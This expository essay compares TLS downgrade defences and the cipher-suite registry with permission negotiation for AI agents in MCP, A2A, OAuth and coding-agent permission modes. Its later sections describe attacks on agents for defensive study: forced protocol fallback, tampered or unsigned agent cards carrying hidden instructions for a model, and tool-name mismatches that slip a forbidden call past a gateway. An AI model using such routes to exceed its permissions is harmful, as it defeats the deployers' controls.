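In the current specification, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to TLS 1.2 must set the last eight bytes of its random value to 44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01. The first seven spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. If the server agrees to an even older version, which Rescorla now forbids, the last byte is 00 instead of 01. A client that supports TLS 1.3 must check for these values whenever a server answers with an older version, and abort if it finds one.

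Suppose both sides support TLS 1.3, but an attacker has altered the client's offer to look like TLS 1.2. The server adds the marker, which tells the client that the server supports TLS 1.3. If the server supports only TLS 1.2, its random value has no marker and the connection proceeds. The chance that this random value ends in one of the two marker values by accident is about one in nine quintillion.

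The attacker can't remove the marker either, because in TLS 1.2 the server's signature covers the random values. The protection therefore depends on that signature, the one part of the older handshake that doesn't depend on the negotiated key. In the old RSA key exchange the server signs nothing, so the marker gives no protection.

Bhargavan and colleagues prove that, with their version of these measures on both sides, a client that also supports older versions is as well protected as one facing a server that supports only TLS 1.3. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know the server's private keys, the signatures and hashes are strong, and the two sides use only Diffie–Hellman key exchange. It applies to a simplified model of the protocol, so it doesn't rule out programming errors like the one behind FREAK.

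### Sorting the attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen classify fifteen published downgrade attacks by what the attacker weakened, what kind of flaw allowed it, how the attacker interfered and how much damage resulted. Seven of the attacks together cover the range of this classification.

| Attack | Weakened | Flaw | Method | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | algorithm | implementation | changing messages | broken |
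| Logjam | algorithm | design | changing messages | broken |
| POODLE | version | client's retries, SSL 3.0's design | blocking messages | broken |
| DROWN | algorithm | trust model | changing messages | broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | algorithm | implementation | blocking messages | weakened |
| Removing encryption from email | use of TLS at all | design | changing messages | broken |
| False retry in TLS 1.3 Draft 10 | algorithm | design | adding messages | weakened |

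POODLE involved two kinds of flaw, because browser makers chose to add the retries while the padding problem came from the SSL 3.0 specification. In DROWN, a well-configured server shared its RSA key with a second server that still ran SSL 2.0, and the attacker used the second server to decrypt secrets meant for the first. An operator could therefore choose a server's cipher suites perfectly, and another machine could still expose its traffic.

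Email shows what happens without a minimum level of security. Mail servers often begin in plain text and then use a command called STARTTLS to switch to encryption. Many are set up to carry on without encryption if the switch fails, so an attacker can keep the connection in plain text just by corrupting the command. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a study that found signs of this on more than 41,000 mail servers.

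In thirteen of the fifteen attacks, the downgrade broke a main security guarantee, and in the other two it only left the parties with a less preferred option. These counts somewhat overstate the practical danger, because several of the attacks were theoretical and the authors assumed the worst about them.

### A new version of the problem

The same weakness is now appearing in the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Many systems use a hybrid key exchange that combines a classical method, such as the elliptic-curve exchange X25519, with a post-quantum one, such as ML-KEM. An attacker must break both to learn the key. But devices often also offer X25519 alone so they can connect to older equipment.

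Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, consider two devices that both prefer the hybrid but use a simple handshake of their own, outside TLS. The final key depends only on the secrets from the two methods:

K = KDF(K_pq ‖ K_ec),

where K_pq is the post-quantum secret, K_ec is the classical one and ‖ means joining them together. An attacker deletes the post-quantum entries from both lists. Each device concludes that the other supports only X25519, and nothing in the resulting key reflects the change. The attack worked every time the authors ran it.

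Their remedy is to include a hash of the transcript τ:

K = KDF(ℓ ‖ K_pq ‖ K_ec ‖ H(τ)),

where ℓ is a fixed label. If the attacker changes either list, the two devices compute different keys and the handshake fails. On a small processor, the authors estimate that the extra hash adds about 11.8% to the computation but only 1.5% to the energy used once radio transmission is included, and it requires no extra messages.

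Gupta and Rana acknowledge that TLS 1.3 already covers its negotiation this way, so their result is a warning to people who use the key exchange without the rest of TLS. Their proof also assumes that the attacker can't break the underlying methods. They say it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which seems too strong. Such an attacker could force the devices onto X25519, break it during the handshake and compute a valid confirmation for the altered transcript, much as in Logjam. The remedy should work against someone who records traffic today and hopes to decrypt it years later, but a quantum computer fast enough to break X25519 during a handshake would defeat it.

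### Why the floor matters as much as the check

Integrity checks protect a choice only if the options an attacker can force are strong enough to keep the check itself secure. Bhargavan and colleagues conclude that if both parties enable an entirely insecure mode, there is "no cryptographically sound way" to stop an attacker from moving them to it. Sometimes one party can prevent the attack by refusing weak options that the other accepts. For example, a browser that refuses 512-bit primes is safe from Logjam even when the server still accepts them.

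In TLS 1.2, almost every algorithm on the list has to be strong, because the check for tampering depends on the negotiated key exchange, hash and MAC. In TLS 1.3, the check depends mainly on the signature and hash algorithms. Besides improving the check, the designers of TLS 1.3 removed the old RSA key exchange, every cipher they considered outdated, and the option for servers to define their own Diffie–Hellman groups. For agent permissions, the equivalent first step would be to decide which modes should be on the menu.

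The minimum strength a browser accepts often stays too low because raising it rules out options that many sites still use. Adrian and colleagues advised browsers to reject primes shorter than 1,024 bits, but they also estimated that about $13 million of special hardware could do the advance work for breaking one 1,024-bit prime in a year. A government could afford that, and breaking a single such prime would have exposed connections to as many as 37.1% of popular HTTPS sites. However, 84% of the popular sites that supported DHE in 2015 used primes of 1,024 bits or fewer, so a browser that insisted on 2,048 bits would have been unable to use DHE with most of them.

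## Why does TLS offer named bundles, and who maintains the list?

A browser can refuse a weak option only if the option has a name that both sides understand the same way. A protocol can give one name to a combination of algorithms, as TLS does with its cipher suites, or name each algorithm separately. That choice determines how many names somebody has to maintain and who checks that the algorithms work together.

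### Naming combinations or naming algorithms

Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, describes the trade-off IETF protocol designers face between naming whole suites and naming each algorithm separately. If a protocol names whole suites, its designers can check once that a combination is complete and that its parts are compatible. A program then only has to recognise the suite's number. But suites multiply as new algorithms arrive. Naming algorithms separately avoids this, but each program has to work out during the handshake which combinations are acceptable. Version 2 of IKE, the protocol for setting up private networks, names algorithms separately. Housley calls each approach "a completely fine design choice" and advises designers to pick one and use it consistently.

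Suppose a protocol supports 5 key exchanges, 4 signature types, 6 ciphers and 3 hash functions. Naming every combination takes 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 identifiers, while naming each algorithm separately takes 5 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 18. TLS 1.3 falls in between, because it names each cipher and hash as a pair but lists key exchanges and signatures individually.

| | Name every combination | Name every algorithm | Split as in TLS 1.3 |
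|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers needed | 360 | 18 | 5 + 4 + (6 × 3) = 27 |
| Extra for one new cipher | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Extra for one new key exchange | 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 | 1 | 1 |

All three designs can express the same 360 combinations. With named suites, experts can leave a bad combination off the list. With separate names, either programmers have to write rules that exclude it, or the protocol's designers have to make sure any choice from one list is safe with any choice from the others.

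The multiplication also appears in the actual list of bundles. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official numbers for internet protocols, publishes the list in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Parameters*, a registry it created in 2005 and last updated on 5 November 2026. ARIA, a South Korean cipher added for TLS 1.2, has 54 entries because each variant needed a separate number for every supported way of exchanging keys and proving identity. Ascon, a newer family of algorithms for small devices, includes both a cipher and a hash function but has only four entries, all in the shorter style of TLS 1.3.

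### What a name leaves open

A suite's name can leave some choices open. In TLS 1.2, the DHE suites specify ephemeral Diffie–Hellman but not the prime. Housley sees some advantage in this, since operators can move to longer primes without waiting for new suites. But this flexibility has also left some programs unable to connect to each other, so he recommends that the two sides negotiate anything the name leaves out.

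TLS 1.2 has no good way for the client and server to agree on a prime for DHE. As Aviram's *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* explains, the server picks the prime, and a client that rejects it can only end the connection, even if both sides support another key exchange that would have worked. The client has no practical way to check that an unfamiliar prime is safe. It can't rely on a list of approved primes either, because many operators generated their own, following advice based on the Logjam research.

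The IETF published Aviram's document in July 2026. Under it, clients must no longer offer DHE in TLS 1.2, but they may still use this kind of key exchange in TLS 1.3, where each group has its own name. The experts who approved the DHE suites had checked the combinations that the suites' names listed, but much of the security depended on a number that wasn't in the name.

### Too many options, or only one

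Housley gives two opposing warnings. The first is that too many choices can be harmful. Once even a modest number of people use an algorithm, removing it will cut somebody off, so weak algorithms stay in use for far too long. Programs also accumulate rarely used code, where bugs can go unnoticed for years, as the export-key bug behind FREAK did. Even a skilled administrator can struggle to configure a long list of options correctly.

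The opposite warning is against building a protocol around a single suite. Such a protocol is attractive because there is nothing to negotiate or configure. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, has one fixed set of algorithms, and replacing any of them requires a new version of the protocol. An attacker can't push two WireGuard users onto a weaker cipher, because the protocol has no other cipher to use.

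Housley gives WEP, the only encryption method in the first Wi-Fi standard, as an example of what can go wrong. Researchers found it quite weak, and replacing it took a very large effort, partly because its designers had tied many details of the protocol to the original algorithm. Even a well-planned replacement is slow. By Housley's account, the move from the hash function SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use, although the specifications and first implementations appeared fairly promptly. Many products added SHA-256 only in their next major release, and some consumer devices never did.

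A new version doesn't remove the need for negotiation either. While some users have updated and others haven't, programs that support both versions need a way to choose between them, and an attacker may be able to interfere with that choice, as in the POODLE attack. The single-suite design therefore seems to work best on networks whose owner can update every device at about the same time. It would be a poor fit for the web, where a server may have to support a television that will never receive another update.

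Housley recommends that every program support a small set of strong algorithms, ideally including a second choice different enough from the first to remain secure if somebody breaks the first. Programs should also use the second choice regularly, because code that nobody runs may not work when it is needed. In TLS 1.3, ChaCha20-Poly1305 is a plausible backup for AES, since an attack on AES would probably not work against it. Housley also thinks it is often better to let experts choose the algorithms and have ordinary users pick from profiles the experts have prepared.

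### Who can add a suite, and who can recommend it?

IANA maintains the TLS registry, but the IETF writes its rules. Until 2018, a new cipher suite needed IETF consensus. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2018) replaced that requirement because experience had shown it was too strict. Now anyone can request an entry by email or through an online form, and IANA normally registers it after a three-week review if the designated experts agree. There are currently three designated experts for cipher suites.

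The experts have to check that a specification is publicly available. It can be a draft that the IETF never published as a standard, or a document on a university website. They can choose to look more closely at the cryptography, but their approval is not an endorsement.

The 2018 rules also introduced a column showing which suites the IETF recommends, because adding a suite had become so easy. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025), which has the same title as the 2018 document, updates those rules without replacing them. It added a third mark, D, to the original Y and N. The three suites on the old television's list in the earlier example each have a different mark.

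| Mark | Meaning | Suite on the television's list |
|---|---|---|
| Y | The IETF recommends it for the purpose it was designed for | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 |
| N | The IETF hasn't evaluated it, or it has only limited uses | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA |
| D | The IETF discourages it, and programs should not or must not use it, depending on the situation | TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA |

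Changing a mark to or from Y or D is much harder than adding an entry. It requires either a new IETF standards document, with expert review, or approval from the IETF's steering group. A D mark must also come with enough information for a reader to find out why the suite is discouraged.

A request from 2018 shows how the two stages work. On 5 December, Nancy Cam-Winget of Cisco asked for TLS 1.3 suites that would detect tampering but leave the data unencrypted, which two industrial standards groups wanted for connected devices. Six days later, in the IETF's *Request to register TLS integrity only cipher suites for TLS 1.3*, the experts approved the request and asked IANA to assign two numbers, both marked "not recommended". In December 2025, new rules changed both marks from N to D, because people normally expect TLS to keep data secret. Factories that don't need to keep their sensor data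 secret can still use the suites.

The registry now contains 356 cipher suites, not counting reserved numbers and special signals such as TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV. Only 14 have a Y, while 94 have an N and 248 have a D. The new rules applied 26 of the D marks in December 2025, and Aviram's document added the other 222 the following July. Those 222 include ten DHE suites that were among the 20 suites the IETF recommended for TLS 1.2 in 2018. A recommendation can therefore go out of date in under eight years, and Salowey and Turner warn in the 2025 rules that the marks may lag behind the latest attacks.

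### Why IANA doesn't delete old entries

Housley advises against changing or removing an identifier once it is in a registry, though it can be marked as deprecated. For example, the hexadecimal number 00 03 identifies a weak suite with a 40-bit key. If IANA deleted that entry and later gave the number to a strong new suite, an old client could send 00 03 to offer the weak suite, and a new server could interpret it as the strong one. The handshake would probably fail, and neither side could detect the cause.

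IANA has set aside several blocks of numbers that have no official suite, with a note that this is to prevent such collisions with software already in use. Keeping the old entries also lets an engineer who finds an unfamiliar number in a server's log look up what it means and why the server should not be accepting it.

### Where the export suites came from

The registry still lists 15 suites with EXPORT in their names. They date from the 1990s, when US export rules generally let companies sell software abroad only if it used short keys. The designers of SSL and TLS included these suites so that a program sold abroad could still connect to one sold in the US. TLS 1.0 had an error message, "export_restriction", for handshakes that broke the rules.

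The suite numbered 00 03 is TLS_RSA_EXPORT_WITH_RC4_40_MD5. Its 40-bit key allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key allows 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many. The designers knew the 40-bit key was weak but chose it to comply with export law.

The United States relaxed its export rules around 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites in 2006, but many servers still accepted them when researchers announced FREAK in 2015. The suites had an N in the registry from 2018 until the IETF changed six of them to D in December 2025 and the other nine in July 2026. An N doesn't necessarily mean that a suite is flawed, so until those changes, suites with 40-bit encryption had the same mark as sound suites that the IETF hadn't evaluated.

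The suites lasted so long mainly because the people who could have removed them had stronger incentives to keep them. Housley observes that people "do not like to introduce interoperability problems, even to preserve security". An operator who turns off an old suite may hear from an angry customer the same day, whereas leaving it on does no visible harm until somebody attacks. Software makers keep the code because operators might need it, and operators leave it enabled because clients might need it. The 2006 deprecation did little on its own to change this, so there is little reason to expect a D mark to change it either.

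Outside pressure seems to work better. Some browsers began to warn users about deprecated algorithms, which gave website owners a reason to upgrade. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsers kept supporting RC4 until one engineer, Andrei Popov, led an effort to stop its use. The paper comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets many of the world's cryptographic standards.

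Governments still influence what goes on the list. The registry includes suites built on Russian and Chinese national algorithms, all marked N. Housley notes that a legal requirement forces people to use such algorithms even if few outsiders have reviewed them. He recommends turning them off by default, so that administrators have to enable them where the law requires them.

### Why every option has to be replaceable

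Barker and colleagues use the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without weakening security or interrupting the systems that use them. Their history suggests that this ability has usually been poor. NIST's first encryption standard, DES, dates from 1977 and had a 56-bit key, which computers eventually became fast enough to guess. NIST adopted Triple DES as a temporary solution in 1999 and AES, the intended replacement, in 2001. It did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years after adopting AES.

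SHA-1 has a similar history. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than intended, and a year later NIST urged US agencies to stop relying on it for digital signatures by the end of 2010. NIST now recommends moving away from it completely by the end of 2030.

The switch to post-quantum cryptography is a much larger job than earlier transitions, which involved one algorithm at a time. A powerful enough quantum computer would break the public-key algorithms in general use today, so organisations have to replace all of them. The new algorithms also take up more room. A signature from ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for an RSA signature of roughly equal strength against ordinary computers. Software that expects short signatures may fail when it receives one that long.

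TLS 1.3 lists key-exchange groups separately from cipher suites, so a server can adopt post-quantum key exchange and keep the same cipher suites. The IETF has frozen TLS 1.2, and new entries in the registry are now meant for TLS 1.3 or later. An operator who runs only TLS 1.2 will therefore have to move to a newer version before adopting post-quantum key exchange.

Until recently, experts expected plenty of time for changes like this. Housley wrote in 2015 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, and Barker and colleagues repeated the point in December 2025. That time now looks shorter. On 2 December 2026, eight large technology companies backed a US government call to move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms as soon as possible (*Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers,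 while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

The two companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. But they moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

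This secrecy makes sense while so many systems remain exposed, but it means the IETF can't easily mark a suite as discouraged in the public registry and explain why. Operators can't remove just the affected algorithms either, because they don't know which ones are affected. For now, the practical response is to move to the post-quantum standards, but only people whose software can already accept a new algorithm can do that.

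The replacements may also need replacing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found by the company's researchers with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack doesn't affect any system in use, and HAWK is separate from ML-DSA, so it's no reason to delay the migration. But it supports Housley's advice to keep a second option with a different design, because an algorithm that withstands one kind of attack can still fail to another.

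### What the registry leaves to each party

The registry gives each option a name and a meaning, but it doesn't require anyone to use or refuse one. Salowey and Turner reported in 2018 that some customers used the list as a checklist for judging whether a product was complete, and that some programmers "blindly implement cipher suites" from it. By that measure, a complete product would have to support all 15 export suites. IANA now prints a warning above the list that algorithms weaken over time and that users need to check whether each one is still secure enough.

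Each party chooses which suites to enable in its own configuration. Barker and colleagues call this local policy, and it can be stricter than any standard. A bank could enable only two of the 14 recommended suites and turn away every client that supports neither. A museum with an old ticket machine might keep a discouraged suite enabled until it can afford a new machine. The two could still discuss their settings without confusion, since each number identifies the same suite for both, but the bank may send only an error message to a client that the museum accepts.

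## What do AI agents and deployers agree on today?

An AI agent and a service it connects to can already agree on a protocol version and a set of features. They have no equivalent of a cipher suite for permissions, apart from drafts such as Somoza's. The service's operator usually issues an access token that limits what the agent may do on the service. The deployer chooses a runtime setting that limits what the agent may do on the deployer's machines.

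### MCP's opening handshake

MCP connects an agent's runtime, the client, to servers that offer tools and data. Suppose the coding agent needs a package from a supplier to fix its failing test. The supplier could run an MCP server with one tool for searching its packages and another for downloading them.

As Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) explains, a client and server used to open each session with three messages:

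1. The client sent "initialize", with the protocol version it wanted, its optional features and the name of its software.
2. The server replied with the same version if it supported it, and otherwise proposed another, normally its newest. It also listed its own features.
3. The client sent "initialized" and began work, or disconnected if it couldn't use the version the server had proposed.

A TLS client sends its whole list of options and lets the server choose, whereas an MCP client proposed one version and the server could reply with one alternative. Neither side in MCP signed the exchange or compared transcripts at the end, so MCP relied on the underlying connection to keep the messages intact.

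The features in these messages described what the client and server could do, not what the agent was allowed to do. A server that declared "tools" had tools to call, but the declaration didn't specify which of them this agent was allowed to use. A client that declared "elicitation" could show the user a question from the server, such as whether to delete three files, but the declaration didn't guarantee that anyone would read the question before answering. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce its own security principles, and left consent and access control to the people building on it.

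### Why MCP dropped the handshake

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released a version with no handshake. Under MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility*, every request includes its protocol version and the client's optional features, and the server accepts or rejects each request independently of the others. A client can request the server's versions and features first, but doesn't have to.

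| | Up to version 2025-11-25 | Version 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before the first tool call | three | none required |
| Client states its version and features | once per session | in every request |
| Server doesn't support the version | proposes one other version | returns an error listing all the versions it supports |
| Server needs a feature the client lacks | must do without it for the session | returns an error naming the feature |

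The main reason for the change was scale. The official MCP software libraries get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement. A large service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. Any copy can now answer any request. Under the old design, the copy that answered the handshake held the session, so later requests had to reach that copy or one that shared its storage. If the copy crashed, the client had to start again.

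In the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, the maintainers considered making the handshake optional. They decided against it because every program would then need two sets of code to build and test. Programs that support both old and new versions have two sets anyway, for now.

Without a session, the server also has to check the client's identity and authority on every request. The client and server no longer settle terms once for everything that follows, the way a browser and website do when they agree on a cipher suite.

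The new version requires each HTTP request to repeat the tool's name in a header, so that a company's gateway can apply permission rules without reading the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request if the two names disagree. Otherwise, an agent could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Older versions lack this check, so the maintainers advise gateways that rely on these headers to refuse requests that state an older version or no version.

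### Falling back to the old version

Some servers still use the old handshake, so a client that supports both designs has to find out which one a server uses. Over HTTP, it can send a request in the new format. If the server answers with status 400, the general code for a bad request, the client should read the rest of the reply. An error that belongs to the new version shows that the server is up to date, so the client should correct its request or pick another version from the server's list. If the rest of the reply is empty or unfamiliar, the client falls back to the old handshake.

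Other MCP servers run as programs on the user's machine. For these, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) recommends sending a test message first. The client treats any unfamiliar error as a sign of an old server. It treats no response the same way, because some old servers don't respond to anything that arrives before the handshake.

This fallback looks a lot like the retries behind POODLE, in which browsers took a failed connection as a sign of an old server. An attacker who could forge an empty 400 reply could push an MCP client back to the 2025 version even though the server supported the new one. The fallback rule also has no counterpart to TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, so the client can't signal that it tried the newer version first. A server that supports both versions answers in whichever one the client uses.

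An underlying TLS connection prevents most of this. If the client connects over HTTPS, an attacker on the network can block a request but can't forge a reply. Whether blocking is enough for the attack to work depends on what the client does when it gets no reply. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, gives fairly cautious rules for a client set to choose the protocol revision automatically.

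| Result of the client's test message | Server reached over HTTP | Program on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised error from the new version | stays with the new version | stays with the new version |
| Other error reply, apart from those below | old handshake | old handshake |
| No reply | reports a timeout | old handshake |
| Refusal for lack of authorisation | reports the refusal | does not arise |
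| Server failure (status 500 or above) | reports the failure | does not arise |

A network attacker therefore can't force this client to fall back by blocking its HTTP requests. The client does fall back when a local program doesn't respond, but its messages to that program never cross the network.

However, a company gateway that decrypts traffic is itself a TLS endpoint, and it could cause a fallback by accident. Under the July rules, a gateway that finds a faulty header must return an error status such as 400 but need not include an MCP error. A client that supports both designs could then mistake an up-to-date server for an old one. It may also store that conclusion, and the TypeScript guide warns that such a stored conclusion keeps working silently after the operator upgrades the server.

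The damage would probably be much smaller than in POODLE, because an MCP client that falls back to an older version still runs over TLS and mainly loses newer checks, such as the comparison of header and body. A deployer can prevent this fallback by pinning the client to the new version as a minimum, but the client then can't connect to any server whose operator hasn't updated.

If only one side supports an optional MCP extension, that side must either carry on without it or reject the request. Carrying on is harmless when the extension only improves how results look on screen. But if a safety setting were an extension, carrying on would drop the protection, much as mail servers send messages in plain text when they can't start encryption.

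### Agent cards

In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, an agent's operator publishes a file called an agent card at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, its skills, its optional features and the addresses where it accepts requests. It can also include how a client should prove its identity.

The addresses appear in the agent's order of preference, each with a version and a message format. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, a client takes the first one it can use and gives up if it can't use any of them. This is the part of A2A most like choosing a cipher suite, although the client, rather than the server, chooses, and the choice affects only how the two agents exchange messages.

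The card defines skills more loosely. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a skill consists of names, tags and examples with no formal meaning, so a client needs a model or its own lookup table to match a task to an agent. If the supplier's card listed "package lookup" as a skill, the software company still couldn't tell what the supplier's agent would record about the request. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, so a client has to know the agent's web address already or find it in somebody's catalogue.

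An operator can sign the card, but A2A doesn't require it. The same card can be written with its fields in different orders, so the signer converts it to a standard layout before signing. Version 1.0 of A2A, which its maintainers froze in about March 2026, specifies these steps exactly. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that, under the specification, clients should verify a card's signature if it has one.

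An attacker who can alter a card can also delete its signature, and a client that checks only the signatures it finds would accept the result. To prevent this, the client has to require a signature. The checking function in A2A's Python library rejects unsigned cards, but only if the developer uses it. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and checking are separate options that developers have to turn on. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that a tampered card could send a client to the wrong machine or remove a requirement to log in.

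HTTPS already protects a card in transit from the operator's website. A signature adds most when the card passes through a catalogue or when an attacker has taken over the website. Even then, a valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key approved the text. Ghumare advises clients to decide separately whether they trust the organisation that holds the key. An organisation could sign a card that exaggerates what its agent can do, or one whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for the client's model.

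### What AgentRFC found

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) examined MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols in March 2026. They extracted the rules from each protocol's documents, including 37 from eight MCP documents, and recorded whether each was mandatory, recommended or optional. They then modeled each protocol in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next. The models include an attacker who can alter messages, plant instructions in a tool's output and make false claims about an agent's abilities.

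A program searched every state that small versions of these models could reach, with two or three agents, for any that broke one of 11 security principles. One principle is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A],

where the left side is what agent A delegates to agent B and the right side is what A could do in the first place. If the coding agent may only read the supplier's packages, it mustn't be able to give another agent the right to publish them. A2A had no rule to prevent this.

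The search found 33 violations in the five specifications. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on working software and reported that some of the problems occurred there too. Some of the 33 violations break a protocol's existing rules, such as a requirement that MCP servers clean up what their tools return, which the official software did not follow. Others are missing protections that the researchers consider necessary but the protocol never guaranteed, like the limit on delegation. The number is therefore a better guide to how much the protocols leave out than to how many bugs they contain. Zheng and Zhang add that some apparent violations may come from ambiguous wording, especially in one protocol that exists only as a white paper.

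They also report that none of the protocols cryptographically binds an agent's declared abilities to the agent that declares them. For A2A this seems slightly too strong, because an operator could already sign a card, as the researchers mention. It would be more accurate to say that no protocol required a signature. Without one, a client that receives a list of tools from a catalogue or gateway cannot independently check that the list is what the server's operator published.

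Combining protocols made security worse. In models of five combinations, 20 of 21 additional security conditions failed. In one case, an action that needed the user's consent under one protocol could go through another that had no consent step. Similarly, in the DROWN attack on TLS, a second, older server could expose the traffic of a well-configured one.

The study predates MCP's July revision and cites the first version, from November 2024. Its criticisms of how MCP sessions end no longer apply in the same form, because MCP no longer has sessions. However, the official change list, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), includes no signature for the tools a server declares, so that gap appears to remain.

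### OAuth scopes

Agents usually get access to outside services through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program without giving it a password. The program asks an authorisation server for one or more scopes, which are short names for kinds of access, such as "packages:read". If the user or an administrator agrees, the server issues a token, which the service checks on every request. The version history in Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* shows that MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025.

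Scopes are much closer to permissions than MCP's features are. The supplier's server can block an agent from publishing a package if its token only allows reading, whatever the model tries to do. But each service defines its own scopes, so the same name can mean different things on different services, and there is no public registry like the one for TLS. A scope also applies only within the service. Once the coding agent has read a package, the token doesn't limit where the agent sends the contents.

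OAuth allows limited bargaining. If a token doesn't cover a request, the service can refuse it and the client can ask the authorisation server for more access, which developers call step-up. The July release clarified how scopes accumulate during step-up (Model Context Protocol, *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate*, 2026). Accumulation is convenient, but an agent that runs for weeks could end up with far more access than any one of its tasks requires.

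A2A lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for a credential or a person's approval. The client can answer, negotiate, refuse or pass the request to whoever gave it the task. Pausing doesn't itself authorise anything. Ghumare explains that the agent also can't assume a credential received for one step covers later messages.

The July revision also made clients check which authorisation server sent a reply, because a client that deals with many servers can be tricked into giving one server's login code to another. For now, the client makes this check only if the reply names its sender. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject replies that don't name their sender, which would close a gap like the one optional signatures leave in agent cards.

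The Model Context Protocol blog describes an MCP extension for company-managed access that lets a deployer choose the servers centrally instead of leaving the choice to individual employees. The deployer can then connect those servers when each employee first logs in, and the model has no part in the choice.

### Permission modes in coding agents

On the deployer's own machines, access depends mainly on the runtime's permission mode. Claude Code can ask the user to approve actions, send them to a classifier in auto mode, or skip the permission checks in bypassPermissions mode. In OpenAI's Codex, the nearest equivalents to auto and bypassPermissions are Auto-review and Full Access. A deployer who allows "auto" in one product can't assume that a similarly named mode in the other gives the same protection.

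The person running the agent picks a mode from the vendor's fixed menu, without negotiation. In Claude Code, a user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can set a default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, after tests in which the classifier blocked more dangerous commands than people did.

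Some terms are fixed even in auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the runtime goes back to asking the user.

Many people had chosen much looser settings before the default changed. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing every command that starts Python, since a Python program can delete files or open network connections. If both figures are shares of all active users, as their sum of 48% suggests, almost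 everyone who wrote a rule allowing shell commands wrote one with hardly any limit.

These figures need some care because Anthropic published them to explain why it was changing the default. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable on them, where skipping the checks is reasonable. Still, the incentives resemble those that kept the export suites in use. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, because commands that matched them would otherwise bypass the classifier.

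People seem to object more often when they see the terms together. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans because they were poor ways to do the job, so the difference doesn't measure attention to safety alone. But it gives some reason to think a deployer would examine one set of permissions before work starts more carefully than a hundred separate prompts.

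## What would a handshake for agent permissions look like?

Two agents could settle their permissions before work starts if each presented a signed list of terms and both kept to what the lists have in common. Somoza's Agent Trust Negotiation draft of May 2026 develops this idea for agents from different organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and it has expired. No later version was on record in late August, though one may have appeared since. Its file name refers to DMSC, which Somoza describes as a working group, but IETF slides from July 2026 list DMSC only as a discussion session. The only implementation is a prototype in which two made-up agents complete the handshake, and it has not had a security audit.

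The IETF has not settled what to build for agent permissions. At a meeting in July 2026, participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group on communication between agents, but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), another individual draft, reports that organisations still have no shared baseline for authorising each other's agents. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how the group that maintains OAuth is also reconsidering some old assumptions now that software acts with less human involvement.

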